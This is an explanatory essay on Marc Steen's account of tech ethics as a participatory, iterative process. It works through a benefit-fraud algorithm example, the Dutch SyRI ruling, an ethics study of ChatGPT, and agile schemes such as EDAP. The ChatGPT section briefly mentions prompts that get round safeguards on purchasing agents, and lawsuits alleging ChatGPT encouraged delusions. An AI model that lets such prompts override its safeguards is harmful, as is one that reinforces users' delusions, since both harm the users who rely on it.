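# Marc Steen on ethics as a participatory and iterative process

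## Why Steen says ethics is more than weighing outcomes and following rules

Marc Steen is a senior research scientist at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. He trained as an industrial design engineer at Delft University of Technology, worked for the electronics maker Philips and the telecom operator KPN, and turned to ethics after about ten years in industry. He later earned a law degree. His projects often concern data, algorithms and AI in justice and security. On TNO's page *Marc Steen*, he describes his mission as helping to create "a just society in which people can live well together".

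Steen's book *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech*, published in October 2022, draws on his 25 years of research, design and consultancy work. In a later summary, also titled *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech*, Steen (2024) writes that the book is for developers, designers and managers, and for people who buy technological systems or make policy about them. In May 2023, Communications of the ACM (2023), the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published "Ethics as a Participatory and Iterative Process", a three-page Viewpoint that he based on the book.

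In *Doing Ethics with Marc Steen*, a podcast interview from the same month, Byford and Steen (2023) talk about where the book came from. Colleagues and clients kept asking Steen to help them "with ethics", which they thought of as a hurdle to get over or a rubber stamp. Some wanted advice on data protection, and he told them to find a lawyer. He said he could help by organising a process.

### What "doing ethics" means

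Steen calls this process "doing ethics" and defines it in the Viewpoint as "a participatory and iterative process of ethical reflection, inquiry, and deliberation". It is participatory because the team does it with other people, including stakeholders (anyone who builds, commissions, uses or is affected by the system). It is iterative because the team returns to its questions as the project changes. Deliberation means discussing an issue from several sides to decide what to do. Steen divides the process into three steps, from naming issues to testing decisions.

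Ethics as a participatory and iterative process differs from the more familiar checklists, professional codes and one-time approvals. An ethics checklist is a list of rules and norms that a team goes through to comply with them. A professional code, such as that of the ACM, sets duties for the members of a profession whatever they are building. With one-time approval, a committee or an expert looks at a plan and says yes or no. In the slides *Ethics for people who work in tech*, Steen (2023) has a client ask for this kind of approval: "Can you give us an 'okay' for our project?" Doing ethics can exist alongside all three, and Steen tells teams that they must still obey the law and their codes. He objects to the idea that a team has finished with ethics once it has complied.

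The similar phrase "ethics-as-practice" is wider and has its own history in the study of organisations, where it means that ethics lies in what people do at work as well as in principles or codes. In *Business ethics as practice*, Kornberger, Clegg and Rhodes (2007) argued that the ethics an organisation displays comes from continuing debate and contest over moral choices, in situations that managers find ambiguous and unpredictable. Like Steen, they wanted to get beyond legalistic approaches. But they write mainly about how organisations work rather than how to run a project, so one could accept their account of firms and still think that a software team would do best with a good checklist.

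### The argument

Steen's argument, which he spreads over several texts, is roughly as follows. People who build technology make choices that carry values, mostly without saying so. They share responsibility for the results because those results affect others. Comparing outcomes and following rules cover only part of what is at stake, so a project must make room for an ethical process that continues throughout the work.

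Steen's claim about choices is the easiest to defend. In *Ethics as a process of reflection and deliberation*, an essay for the trade magazine Computer Weekly, he describes how an algorithm is made. People decide which data to collect or leave out, and which labels to use. If the training photographs show mainly light-skinned faces, the software will have trouble with dark-skinned ones, even if nobody on the team wanted that.

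Responsibility is harder to share out. In the book, Steen ties it to knowledge and to agency, meaning a person's power to act, so people who know more are responsible for more. Andrew Rebera, a philosopher at KU Leuven, reviewed the book favourably in *'Doing' technology ethics* (2023) but questioned how this applies to an employee who has read Steen, knows that a project needs to change, and has no say over its budget, deadline or contract. Steen acknowledges such constraints, but Rebera finds no clear account of where that person's responsibility ends. Responsibility can still be shared if each person's share is proportional to what they can actually influence. Managers and clients would then bear more of it than the programmers who make up much of the book's readership.

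Steen usually illustrates the limits of comparing outcomes with the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in 1967. In it, a runaway tram will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. Steen discussed the case at length in 2024 in *The Problem with the Trolley Problem and the Need for Systems Thinking*, published in Communications of the ACM. There he mainly criticizes the Moral Machine, an online survey in which MIT researchers asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The survey drew 40 million responses. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, and their other preferences varied between cultures.

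Steen gives two reasons why a car maker can't use the survey's results to program a car. First, what people say they would do does not determine what anyone ought to do. Second, the survey drew pedestrians as types, such as a businessman with a suitcase or a criminal with a mask and loot. A real car can't identify who is in the road, and we would not want people to wear labels to make that possible.

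He then asks why the tram had no horn, why its brakes failed, whether the company had cut the maintenance budget or laid off the people who knew how to repair the brakes, and whether the driver had slept. Someone who works for a tram company can do something about most of these problems, but none of them appears in a puzzle with one lever and two tracks. Steen uses the term "systems thinking" for looking at the organisation and rules around a device as well as the device itself.

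The article makes a good case against comparing outcomes narrowly, but a weaker one against comparing outcomes at all. Someone who cares only about consequences can also ask about the brakes, and should, since fixing them saves all six people. Steen would probably agree, because consequentialism, the view that judges actions by their results, is one of the four perspectives he asks teams to use. His complaint is about who decides whose benefits and harms count. Somebody has to decide whether to include the pedestrians along with the car owners before anyone can add up the benefits and harms, and they can't settle that question by adding.

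Steen argues much less for the claim that ethics is more than following rules than for the claim about outcomes. He describes the checklist in two sentences of the Viewpoint. The best support for the claim about rules is that they can conflict, as when a city has a duty to keep a square safe and another to respect the privacy of the people crossing it, and that a list can't contain problems nobody has foreseen.

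Steen's argument also has a gap. If a team has considered too few outcomes or duties, it could simply compare more outcomes or add to its checklist. It needs a continuing process only if it cannot know at the outset which effects and duties will matter, or cannot identify them on its own. Both seem likely for new technology, but Steen tends to assume them rather than argue for them.

### Barrier and steering wheel

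Steen (2023) compares ethics to a steering wheel. In *Technology ethics*, a post for his publisher, he asks readers to imagine the project as a vehicle that ethics helps to bring "safely from A to B". Many people, he writes, instead picture ethics as a judge wagging a finger or a barrier that stands in the way of innovation. A team that uses ethics to steer can make small corrections throughout the project, which take little effort if they come early, instead of getting a single yes or no, usually late.

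The steering wheel image helps sell the idea to engineers, but that may also be its weakness, because it assumes the project will go ahead. In the interview, Steen says clients like his approach because they can continue their project, which is "precisely the idea". But some projects ought to stop. Steen discusses SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which a court in The Hague banned in 2020 because its use violated the right to private life. In that case, citizens needed a barrier. Steen's process does leave room for that, since he suggests that a team working on self-driving cars might ask whether public transport would solve the problem better. But the steering wheel is a poor image for that question, which is about whether to make the trip at all.

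### Where the idea comes from

Steen had already expressed this idea before the book, in *Upon Opening the Black Box of Participatory Design* (2011), which is about projects in which designers work with future users. The title is a reply to the political theorist Langdon Winner, who had complained in 1993 that sociologists opened the "black box" of technology development and found it empty because they avoided moral questions. Steen found the black box of participatory design "filled with ethics", even when the participants were unaware of it.

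Steen meant quite ordinary moments. In one project his team ran four workshops with police officers. At the first, the officers and designers together named four problems the officers had. Afterwards the team chose the one closest to its own plan for a telecom application and ignored the others. In a workshop with call-centre staff, Steen held back which technology the session was about, hoping for freer ideas, until a participant said after half an hour that he felt manipulated. An ordinary checklist would probably have missed both. These two anecdotes from Steen's own projects show that ethical choices go unnoticed, but not that a more deliberate process would catch them. In 2011 Steen himself only speculated that more awareness would bring benefits, and said he could not yet articulate them.

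In the essay, Steen set aside duties and consequences as too general for the particulars of design work. He relied instead on other traditions, including the American philosopher John Dewey's idea of joint inquiry, in which people explore a problem and try out answers together. Over the following decade he brought duties and consequences back, and by 2023 they were two of the four perspectives.

### Does the argument need a theory of morality?

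Rebera quotes a much bolder claim from Steen's book, that "people construct morality through social interactions and processes", and reads it as a rejection of moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. In the interview, Steen likewise says that human rights are a social construct, made by people looking for ways to live together well, and that he does not believe in universal duties.

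Steen's case for doing ethics requires only that project teams are fallible and that other people know things the teams don't. It does not depend on the idea that people construct moral facts. A realist who thinks that there are moral facts can still admit that a team is likely to miss some of them, and that talking to the people affected is a good way to find out what it missed. Astronomers check one another's observations even though they don't think they construct the planets.

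Steen's claim that people make morality by interacting may even weaken his case. If it is true, it is harder to explain what is wrong with a deliberation that runs smoothly but ends in a decision that harms someone who took no part in it. The claim also fits poorly with his objection to the Moral Machine, that what people prefer does not show what is right. He could reply that a survey collects first reactions, while deliberation tests them against reasons and other people's experience. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the quality of the interaction rather than on social interaction as such, and a realist can also accept that this quality matters.

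### Does the contrast with compliance hold?

People use checklists in more ways than Steen's definition allows. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues warned that teams may misuse checklists that do not fit their needs, and designed one on fairness with 48 practitioners. They concluded that such a list could turn improvised habits into a regular procedure and support individuals who were already raising the subject. This could help Rebera's powerless employee, who may find it easier to point to an item on a list than to start an awkward conversation. In a later paper, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues addressed the familiar problem that general-purpose lists may not be specific enough for practitioners to use until someone adapts them to the case.

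A recent training scheme comes closer to Steen's approach. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) give groups of up to seven people a checklist to help them start. They deliberately leave it incomplete and ask the groups to argue about which issues are serious. They recognise the objection that checklists encourage "tick-box" ethics, where people take a completed form as proof that all is well, and they use discussion to address it. Steen has made lists too. The 2011 essay includes a printable reminder card with questions, and his 2023 post supplies a checklist, remarking that many people like one now and then. It is therefore more useful to distinguish lists by whether they prompt discussion or end it.

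The law has also moved closer to Steen's description of ethics. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to run a risk management system, which it defines as a "continuous iterative process planned and run throughout the entire lifecycle". Providers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, account for what they learn once the system is on the market, and adopt measures to manage the risks. Providers do not have to do this yet, because an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

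Steen's title describes ethics as both participatory and iterative. For these systems, complying with the law will therefore require an iterative process, but mostly not a participatory one. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm minors or other vulnerable groups, but it does not require them to talk to those groups.

Rebera thought Steen paid too little attention in the book to the relation between ethics and law. Steen does complain in it that people reduce privacy to data protection, but Rebera thinks the larger practical obstacle is that organisations mistake ethics as a whole for compliance. He expects many readers who try Steen's approach to face this. Steen had partly conceded the point weeks before the review appeared, when he told Byford that laws and codes are in the book but don't get much attention, and that "maybe that's a flaw". He explained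 that the book was a reaction against people who see only compliance.

His later work contains a better reply. In a study of ChatGPT, Steen and three TNO colleagues used the seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group as an agenda for discussion. Prégent and Grinbaum build their checklist on the same seven requirements. An official list can evidently start the kind of inquiry Steen wants, and it has the practical advantage that compliance departments will recognise it. They may not pay for the hours of discussion, though, which is closer to what worried Rebera.

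## The three steps and the four ethical perspectives, with a worked example

Steen's Viewpoint lists three steps for those hours of discussion. The team first identifies issues in its project that could become problems. Steen writes that a handful works best, so a team with more should cluster them and a team with fewer should keep exploring. The team then holds dialogues about these issues with people inside and outside the organisation, to hear different views. Finally, it makes decisions, tests them in small experiments, and is open and accountable about the results.

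This can take very little time. Steen suggests a two-hour workshop, or a regular item on the agenda of monthly project meetings. In their interview, Byford and Steen discuss a trial in which a team builds a feature differently for two months, watches what happens and then adjusts it.

Whoever leads the discussion also moves it between levels of detail, which Steen calls zooming out and zooming in. If the team is arguing about a button on the screen, the leader asks about the business model behind the product. If people are talking about fairness in general, the leader asks which option on the screen would make this product fairer. Both moves are useful because a team can easily stay at one level, discussing buttons without asking who pays, or supporting fairness without working out what it means for the design.

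### The four perspectives

To find and discuss issues, teams look at their project from four perspectives, which Steen takes from moral philosophy.

A team using consequentialism asks what good and bad effects its system will have, and tries to increase the good and reduce the bad. Economists call the effects this calculation leaves out "externalities", and Steen blames them for supply chains that start in dirty mines and end in offshore dumps. The effects can also be good in total but badly distributed, as when many people save a few minutes and a few lose their jobs.

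With duty ethics, a team asks what it owes to people and what rights they have. Immanuel Kant, its best-known proponent, held that we must never treat people merely as means. When the client is a government agency, Steen wants the team to ask whether the goal is legitimate, whether the system can help achieve it, and whether the harm is proportionate to the benefit. People who think only about duties can get stuck when two duties conflict, and they may never ask whether the product is worth building.

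Steen uses "relational ethics" for care ethics, feminist ethics and several non-Western traditions, such as Confucianism and Ubuntu, that regard people as dependent on each other. A team using this perspective asks how its system will change the way people treat each other, and who will gain power. *Alternative perspectives* gives the example of glasses that lay digital images over the real world. Someone talking to the wearer can't tell whether the glasses are filming, or whether the wearer is watching something else, and the footage probably ends up with a large technology company. A team could easily miss this if it looked only for drawbacks and breaches of rights. But a team that sees a relationship will suffer still needs another way to decide how much damage is acceptable.

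With virtue ethics, which in the West goes back to Aristotle, a team asks whether its system will help people develop qualities such as honesty and self-control, and which qualities the team itself needs. A virtue is the right middle between two extremes, and where that middle lies depends on the person and the situation. Steen imagines a bystander who sees one person beating up another. A strong bystander shows courage by stepping in, and a weak one by keeping back and calling the police. Good character has limits as a guide, though, because a fair and courageous team can still choose the wrong setting for an algorithm if it has not looked at the error rates.

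Steen describes consequentialism and duty ethics as products of the European Enlightenment, with an "objective and calculating" outlook on people. "Calculating" is an odd description of Kant, who held that human dignity cannot be traded for anything else. Steen's claim about what happens in projects is more convincing. In the ChatGPT study, he and his colleagues report that teams in industry talk mostly about impacts and obligations, and much less about relationships and virtues. This is their impression from their own projects rather than a count, but it is plausible. If they are right, the main practical use of the four perspectives is to get teams to discuss the two they neglect.

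### A fraud algorithm, step by step

One of Steen's examples is an algorithm that flags possible benefit fraud. He weighs more efficient detection against the cost of building and maintaining the system, the harm to people it wrongly flags, and the agency's work to correct the errors. He gives no figures, so all the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them, or 1,000, commit fraud. The team has built two versions of the algorithm. The broad version catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants. The strict version catches 70% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest claimants.

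| | Broad version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 900 | 700 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 300 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 4,950 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 41% |

In the first step, the team might list five issues: honest people who come under suspicion, whether claimants can find out about a flag and respond to it, how much personal data the system uses, whether false flags fall mainly on certain neighbourhoods, and what caseworkers do when they see a flag.

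Counting partly helps the team assess what happens to honest people under suspicion. Both versions of the algorithm do far better than chance. The strict version finds 700 frauds in 1,690 checks, while the same number of random checks would find about 17. The table also shows that even when an algorithm wrongly flags only 1% of honest people, most of the people it flags are honest, because honest claimants far outnumber fraudulent ones.

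The strict version flags 3,960 fewer honest people than the broad one but misses 200 more frauds, which is about 20 fewer false flags for each extra fraud missed. A team that considers only total benefit and harm should therefore prefer the broad version only if catching one more fraud does more good than 20 false flags do harm. If each fraud caught saves €10,000, this means a false flag must cost less than about €500, including everything the claimant goes through.

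How a flag affects the claimant depends mostly on what the agency does with it. Answering a letter that asks for a missing document may take an hour, but a claimant whose payments are stopped may fall behind with the rent. Steen mentions the thousands of Dutch parents who were enormously harmed when the authorities wrongly suspected them of fraud. So the team can't finish the consequentialist calculation without looking at how the agency uses the algorithm.

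That is a good reason for the second step. Claimants know what it is like to receive such a letter, and caseworkers know how they read a flagged file. A caseworker may treat the claimant as a suspect from the start, which harms their relationship even if the investigation finds nothing. Caseworkers need a virtue too, somewhere between obeying every flag and ignoring them all, and they are more likely to develop it if someone tells them that 59% of the strict version's flags are wrong. The developers may need courage if the client measures success by the number of frauds caught.

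In the third step, the team might choose the strict version and decide that a flag leads only to a letter that explains the flag and invites a reply. It could try this on 5,000 claimants. It should expect about 35 correct flags and 50 false ones, enough to learn a good deal about how caseworkers and claimants react. It would learn much less about fraud that goes unflagged. About 15 frauds would remain among the roughly 4,900 people without a flag, and checking 500 of them at random would probably find one or two.

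The experiment itself also raises an ethical problem, because it uses the personal data of 5,000 real people and puts about 50 honest ones under suspicion. The team must decide beforehand whether it has the right to do this.

### The ruling on SyRI

SyRI, the Dutch system that The Hague District Court (2020) banned, was a real algorithm of this kind. It linked files from different public bodies. According to the judgment, it gave points for each risk indicator and produced a possible hit only if the score reached a cut-off. Raising such a cut-off is one way to turn a broad version into a strict one.

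The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, noted undisputed estimates of at least half a billion euros in welfare fraud, and said that the state should use new technology to fight it. The claimants argued that SyRI had produced no results, but the court replied that the government did not have to show beforehand that the system was effective.

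The court objected to the secrecy around SyRI. The government would not disclose the indicators or the risk model, because people might then adjust their behaviour. It had no legal duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, although a report on them could stay in a register for two years. The court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against such a report. SyRI could use seventeen broad categories of data, and no independent party reviewed beforehand whether a project needed them. Staff checked the hits for false positives, but the court thought this insufficient because outsiders could not see how staff made the final selection.

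The Hague District Court concluded that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life, and declared it without binding effect. The court's reasoning was not based on how many people SyRI wrongly flagged, so better accuracy alone would not have answered its objections. The court did not forbid fraud algorithms in general. It left open whether other legal safeguards could make up for keeping a risk model secret, and a design team could work on such safeguards.

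Steen uses the case to illustrate duty ethics, but the judgment also deals with relationships. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the court saw a risk that the system would make biased connections, for example with low income or an immigrant background. The court also thought that people who do not trust the state with their data become less willing to provide it. It evidently reached these concerns through the right to private life, without the label "relational ethics", though the label may still help a software team without a judge's training.

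### Seven requirements for ChatGPT

In the ChatGPT study, which appeared online in September 2024 and in the 2025 volume of the journal AI and Ethics, Steen and his three colleagues tried a more systematic version of the first step. They took the seven EU requirements for trustworthy AI:

- People can make their own choices and oversee the system.
- The system is safe and technically reliable.
- It protects privacy and handles data properly.
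- It is transparent.
- It treats people fairly, without discrimination, and takes account of their diversity.
- It is good for society and the environment.
- Someone is accountable for it.

They looked at each requirement from the four perspectives, which gives 28 combinations, and considered effects on individuals, organisations and society. They included organisations because that is where the people who deploy a system can act on those effects. A correction by Steen, de Greeff and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, concerned only remnants of the peer review that were missed in proofreading.

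The team judged 23 of the 28 combinations useful. Duty ethics was useful for all seven requirements, virtue ethics for six, and consequentialism and relational ethics for five each. Steen and his colleagues recognise that duty ethics did so well partly because the expert group that wrote the requirements drew on law.

The method works best on privacy. In terms of duties, privacy is a right that companies must respect. In terms of relationships, people need it to deal with each other freely, and whoever controls their privacy gains power over them. In terms of virtues, people need some privacy to make up their own minds. A team that discussed only data protection would miss most of this. Other combinations of issue and perspective yield very little. For example, the consequentialist entry on accountability is only a remark that one can examine the benefits of having it and the drawbacks of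 lacking it.

Several of the study's observations about ChatGPT are now out of date, and some were already old when it appeared. Steen had made many of them in *Ethical perspectives on ChatGPT*, a 2023 magazine essay that used journalists as its example. Both the study and the essay quote a sentence ChatGPT produced in 2022 that recommends eating glass, to show that it had no common sense and little notion of truth. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" how an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas for solving a decades-old open problem about networks.

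The study also treats ChatGPT as a program that returns text in response to a prompt. OpenAI now sells agents called Dots that can browse the web, send email and make purchases (Fortune, "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...", December 2026). Prompts that get round the safeguards, a risk the study raises, are more serious for such agents because someone who tricks one may be able to spend the user's money.

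The observations about relationships have held up better. Steen and his colleagues recall ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with empathy even after its creator explained how it worked. Tech Policy Press reports in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, in complaints alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions.

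The study is good evidence that four experienced researchers can use the perspectives to produce a long list of issues. But Steen and his colleagues left the dialogues and the decisions outside its scope, so they did not have to choose between the issues, which is where combining perspectives gets difficult.

### The buffet objection

Rebera calls Steen's way of combining the perspectives a "buffet". Steen writes in the book that the perspectives are different and that we should not confuse them, but Rebera finds no clear explanation of what confusing them would mean. This matters because a team that can use any perspective may choose whichever one supports its plans. The fraud team could cite outcomes when the numbers look good and its duty to protect public money when they don't.

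The ChatGPT study contains a partial reply. Steen and his colleagues grant that the theories have different assumptions and may be incompatible, but say that each draws attention to something different, as when we walk around an object to see its different sides. They also give an example of the confusion to avoid, which is a team calculating how much one group's right is worth compared with another's. This must still allow some weighing of rights, since the Hague court weighed privacy against the fight against fraud. The court did so by asking whether the government had justified the intrusion, without setting an amount of benefit that would make it acceptable.

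Walking around an object is a good comparison for the first step, because the team can list all the issues that people notice from their different perspectives. The comparison fits the third step poorly, because the team can put only one version into use.

Rebera also complains that Steen is less critical of the perspectives he favours. The book's chapters on consequentialism and duty ethics have sections on limitations and critique, but those on relational ethics and virtue ethics do not. In the interview, Byford and Steen return to virtue ethics several times, and Steen calls it his favourite because it offers hope that people can unlearn bad habits and learn better ones.

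Rebera names two objections that Steen leaves out. Some philosophers, citing psychology, argue that character influences behaviour less than virtue ethicists suppose, and that mood or the presence of an authority figure also matters. Others point out that virtues are rare and hard to attain. Steen recommends virtue ethics for new technologies, whose effects and rules are still unclear, but Rebera doubts that half-developed virtues are a better guide than thinking about consequences, duties or rights.

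The objection about character weakens Steen's virtue ethics more than his process. If people speak up or stay silent depending on the situation, it makes sense to change the situation, for example by reserving time in every meeting for awkward questions, so that a developer needs less courage to ask one. Steen and his colleagues come close to saying this in the ChatGPT study, where they write that organisations create conditions that help or hinder people in developing virtues. Steen could answer the objection that virtue is scarce by saying that small improvements are enough for his purposes, but then he should not expect virtue ethics to settle hard cases.

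### When the perspectives lead to different decisions

Suppose the agency's finance director wants the broad version because it catches 200 more frauds, while a lawyer and several claimants object. In the Viewpoint, Steen describes a moral compass with the four perspectives at its points. A compass helps people who already know which direction they want to go, but this team disagrees about the direction.

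Steen usually advises looking for a design that removes the conflict. He compares this to camping in the 1970s, when people had to choose between a roomy, heavy tent and a small, light one, until manufacturers had light fabrics and flexible poles. Van de Poel and Royakkers give a more serious example in *The Ethical Cycle* (2007). After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close off the Oosterschelde, a tidal inlet. Environmentalists and fishermen resisted. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would close only when a flood threatened. The public works agency first dismissed the idea as technically unfeasible, but later built the barrier. It cost much more than the original plan, so the conflict between safety and nature was resolved partly by spending more money.

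The fraud team can do some of this. If it fears that people will game its indicators, it could show the full list to an independent inspector instead of publishing it. A better model might also catch more fraud with fewer false flags. But even with the best model it can get, the team has to choose a cut-off, and one that spares more honest people will generally miss more fraud. *Values in Design and Responsible Innovation* (Taebi, 2021) lists balancing the conflicting values as another strategy besides designing the conflict out.

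Van de Poel and Royakkers use wide reflective equilibrium for that balancing. People go back and forth between their judgments about cases, general principles and background theories, and revise them until they fit together. Ethical theories provide reasons in this process but do not determine the answer. The method makes it harder to pick a theory just because it suits a plan, which is a fair answer to the buffet objection. Still, van de Poel and Royakkers accept that people may reasonably disagree about the best solution, and a project team has to decide by a deadline.

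The fraud team would probably do better with a simpler procedure. It could first decide what the agency may not do to claimants, however much money it would save, and then compare the outcomes of the remaining designs. The first step would rule out any design that keeps flags secret without an independent check, or that lets the agency stop payments before hearing the claimant. The team could then use the figure of 20 false flags per extra fraud found to choose between broad and strict flagging, and draw on what claimants and caseworkers have said to write the letter.

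This gives priority to duties, and a strict consequentialist will object that respecting a right can sometimes do too much harm. That is a reason to keep the list of prohibitions short, but an agency with power over people's income is more likely to excuse too much than to forbid too much. If the finance director and the lawyer still disagree about the cut-off, someone with authority has to decide, and should record which objections they overruled and why, so that claimants and auditors can hold them to account.

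## How the process fits iterative and agile development

The fraud team would have to repeat these steps, because its data, its model and the agency's rules keep changing. Much of the software industry already works in cycles, using a family of methods called agile development. Teams build a small part, show it to people, and then plan the next part. In older projects, analysts wrote a full specification, programmers built it, and the customer saw the result near the end.

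Scrum is a widely used version of agile development. The team works in cycles called sprints, which usually last two weeks. A "product owner", who represents the customer, ranks everything the team might build by priority in a list called the backlog. At the start of a sprint, the team chooses items from this list. It meets briefly every day, and at the end of the sprint it shows the working software to the product owner and other stakeholders in a review. The team then holds a retrospective to discuss how it could work better.

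### What Steen takes from design

Steen does not mention agile development in his Viewpoint. He takes iteration from human-centred design, in which designers study the people who will use a product, make a design, test it with them and return to earlier steps as often as necessary. They alternate between problem setting (questioning what the problem is) and solution finding (working out answers). Steen wants ethical discussion in both. During problem setting, a team discusses which concerns and consequences to include. During solution finding, it looks for ways to respect duties and rights that may conflict.

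Suppose caseworkers notice that many claimants flagged for fraud have misread a question about income. If the team only looks for solutions, it might write them a more polite letter. If it also questions the problem, it would ask whether the agency should fix the form first, since a clearer form might make part of the algorithm unnecessary.

In the ChatGPT study, Steen and his colleagues name another iterative process, CRISP-DM, which is common in data projects. Its six phases are understanding the business, understanding the data, preparing the data, modelling, evaluation and deployment. If the evaluation goes badly, the team can return to the first phase and ask again what the organisation needs. This is closer to Steen's idea than an ordinary sprint, because a sprint starts from items already on the list.

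### The three steps in a two-week sprint

Steen's two-hour workshop and monthly agenda item don't depend on any development method. The schedule below shows one way the fraud team could fit his three steps into the ten working days of a sprint.

| Day | Scrum meeting | Ethical work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | The team picks the letter to flagged claimants from the backlog and spends 20 minutes naming issues, such as whether it reads like an accusation |
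| 2–5 | Daily meetings | Two developers discuss a draft with caseworkers and claimants |
| 6–9 | Daily meetings | The team chooses a version and builds it |
| 10 | Review and retrospective | The team explains its choice, starts a small trial and puts unresolved issues on the backlog |

The dialogue and the trial are hard to fit into a sprint. Finding claimants who are willing to talk can easily take longer than four days, so someone has to arrange the dialogue a sprint or two ahead. Claimants also need time to reply to the letter. A two-month trial like the one Byford and Steen discuss would last about four sprints. By the time it ends, the team will be working on something else, so it should add a date for discussing the results to the backlog when the trial starts.

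### A scheme for agile teams

A group in Munich has made a much fuller case for combining ethics with agile work. Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues (2020), in *Ethische Deliberation für agile Softwareprozesse*, presented a scheme called EDAP, short for "ethical deliberation for agile processes". They illustrate it with an imaginary call centre that records conversations for training. The developers' task is to add software that detects emotions in speech, so that trainers can quickly find aggressive calls. The scheme has eight phases:

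1. The team describes the system, the technical options and the stakeholders, who here include customers, call-centre staff and trainers.
2. It collects the relevant values from human rights, professional codes and the stakeholders. The staff's values come through their works council.
3. It looks for bias in the organisation, in the technology and in later use. The imaginary company has already had one case of illegal data use, and emotion software is right at most 77.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for people.
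4. It identifies conflicts, such as the one between staff privacy and the company's profits, and ranks its options using the facts of the case.
5. If this produces no reasonable recommendation, it lists arguments for and against from duty ethics, consequentialism and virtue ethics.
6. It judges whether to pursue the feature at all. If the answer is no, it starts again from phase 2.
7. It works out whether the software can reflect its judgment, and if not, whether it still wants to build the feature.
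8. It decides how to check that the system meets the standards it has set.

The team can move back and forth between phases and uses ethical theory only for hard cases. Steen introduces his four perspectives much earlier, when a team is still looking for issues.

In phase 5 of the call-centre example, the consequentialist arguments are that small compromises are acceptable for the company's success, and that a privacy scandal could damage the company and the developers' reputation. Neither argument is about the employees whose emotions the software rates. Relational ethics, which the scheme leaves out, would lead a team to ask how the ratings will change the way trainers treat staff.

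In later work, the Munich group gave five reasons why agile development suits ethical deliberation:

- Many companies already use agile methods.
- Flat hierarchies encourage people to think independently.
- Existing teams provide a setting for the discussion.
- The discussion stays close to a concrete piece of technology.
- The agile schedule gives the discussion a clear end.

The first reason shows that deliberation would be easy to introduce, but not that it would work well. The fourth is the most convincing. The group imagines a team building an internet-connected talking doll. Partway through, a developer realises that anyone who sees when the doll is active can tell somebody is at home, and a colleague suggests sending dummy data at random times. The team could hardly have discussed that solution before it began designing the connection.

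The clear end is also useful, but it could push people into agreeing too soon. The group's answer is for a team that can't agree in the time available to leave the feature out of that sprint and return it to the product owner with a note of the disagreement. This gives objectors some power to delay the feature, but the product owner can put it back at the top of the list.

### Engineers' judgment and outside voices

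The Munich group relies mainly on software engineers' own judgment, and in EDAP the developers decide whether and how to build the system. The group wants advice from stakeholders and experts, but considers a permanent ethicist on every team too expensive for smaller companies. Steen puts more weight on dialogue with outsiders, and asks people with technical backgrounds to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

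Steen's argument is stronger for the call centre. The developers know how often the software mistakes a loud voice for an angry one, while the staff know whether a manager will use the "training" recordings in their next appraisal. In phase 2, the developers can write down what they think the works council values, but they may guess wrong.

Jan Gogoll, a member of the Munich group, has since questioned whether either engineers or outsiders are enough. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it. The developer may see this as an ordinary technical trade-off and never mention it, so users in a workshop would not learn of it. Even if the developer raises it, managers may trust developers on code but not on ethics. Gogoll therefore considers participation necessary but insufficient. He wants companies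 to teach developers to recognise such issues, and to give developers' ethical observations more weight.

He goes too far when he says that removing one of these obstacles and leaving the others produces no net improvement. In his numerical example, a decision involves ten ethically relevant connections between technical facts and their context. People in the organisation can see six, recognise three, and get one taken seriously enough to affect the decision. If training helped them recognise all six, and one in three of those they recognised still affected it, the total would rise from one to two, which is still poor but twice as good as before.

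### Putting values on the list of work

Another approach is to write the values into the backlog. In *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer (2024) add two clauses to the "user story", a short description of a feature, who wants it and why. One clause is for the values the feature promotes, and the other is for the values it reduces. In the fraud project, a story might read, "As a caseworker, I want to see a claimant's earlier addresses, so that I can check a flag faster, and that fairness to taxpayers is promoted, accepting that claimants' privacy is reduced."

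They call this activity Story Valuation and pair it with an Ethical Review at the end of a sprint. One review question is whether team members would use the new features themselves and let their closest relatives use them. It's a good question for the fraud team, whose members may never have claimed a benefit.

The extra clauses take less work than EDAP's eight phases, and they put a feature's drawbacks where the team will see them. But the word "accepting" makes it easy for a team to record a harm and carry on, so somebody still has to ask whether the claimants accept it.

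The evidence for both methods is limited. Zimmermann and colleagues tried their method on two of their own projects and in a half-day workshop about a fictional same-day delivery service. They found it readable and useful, but had trouble with time management and conflicting stakeholder interests, two of the main difficulties in real projects.

EDAP has had a longer trial. In the study behind *Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design* (2023), 12 master's students developed software in agile teams for just over three months and used EDAP throughout. The researchers found it effective in prompting reflection. However, they chose people who had never worked together, to exclude the influence of an existing development culture. The trial therefore doesn't show whether EDAP would work in a company, which would already have such a culture.

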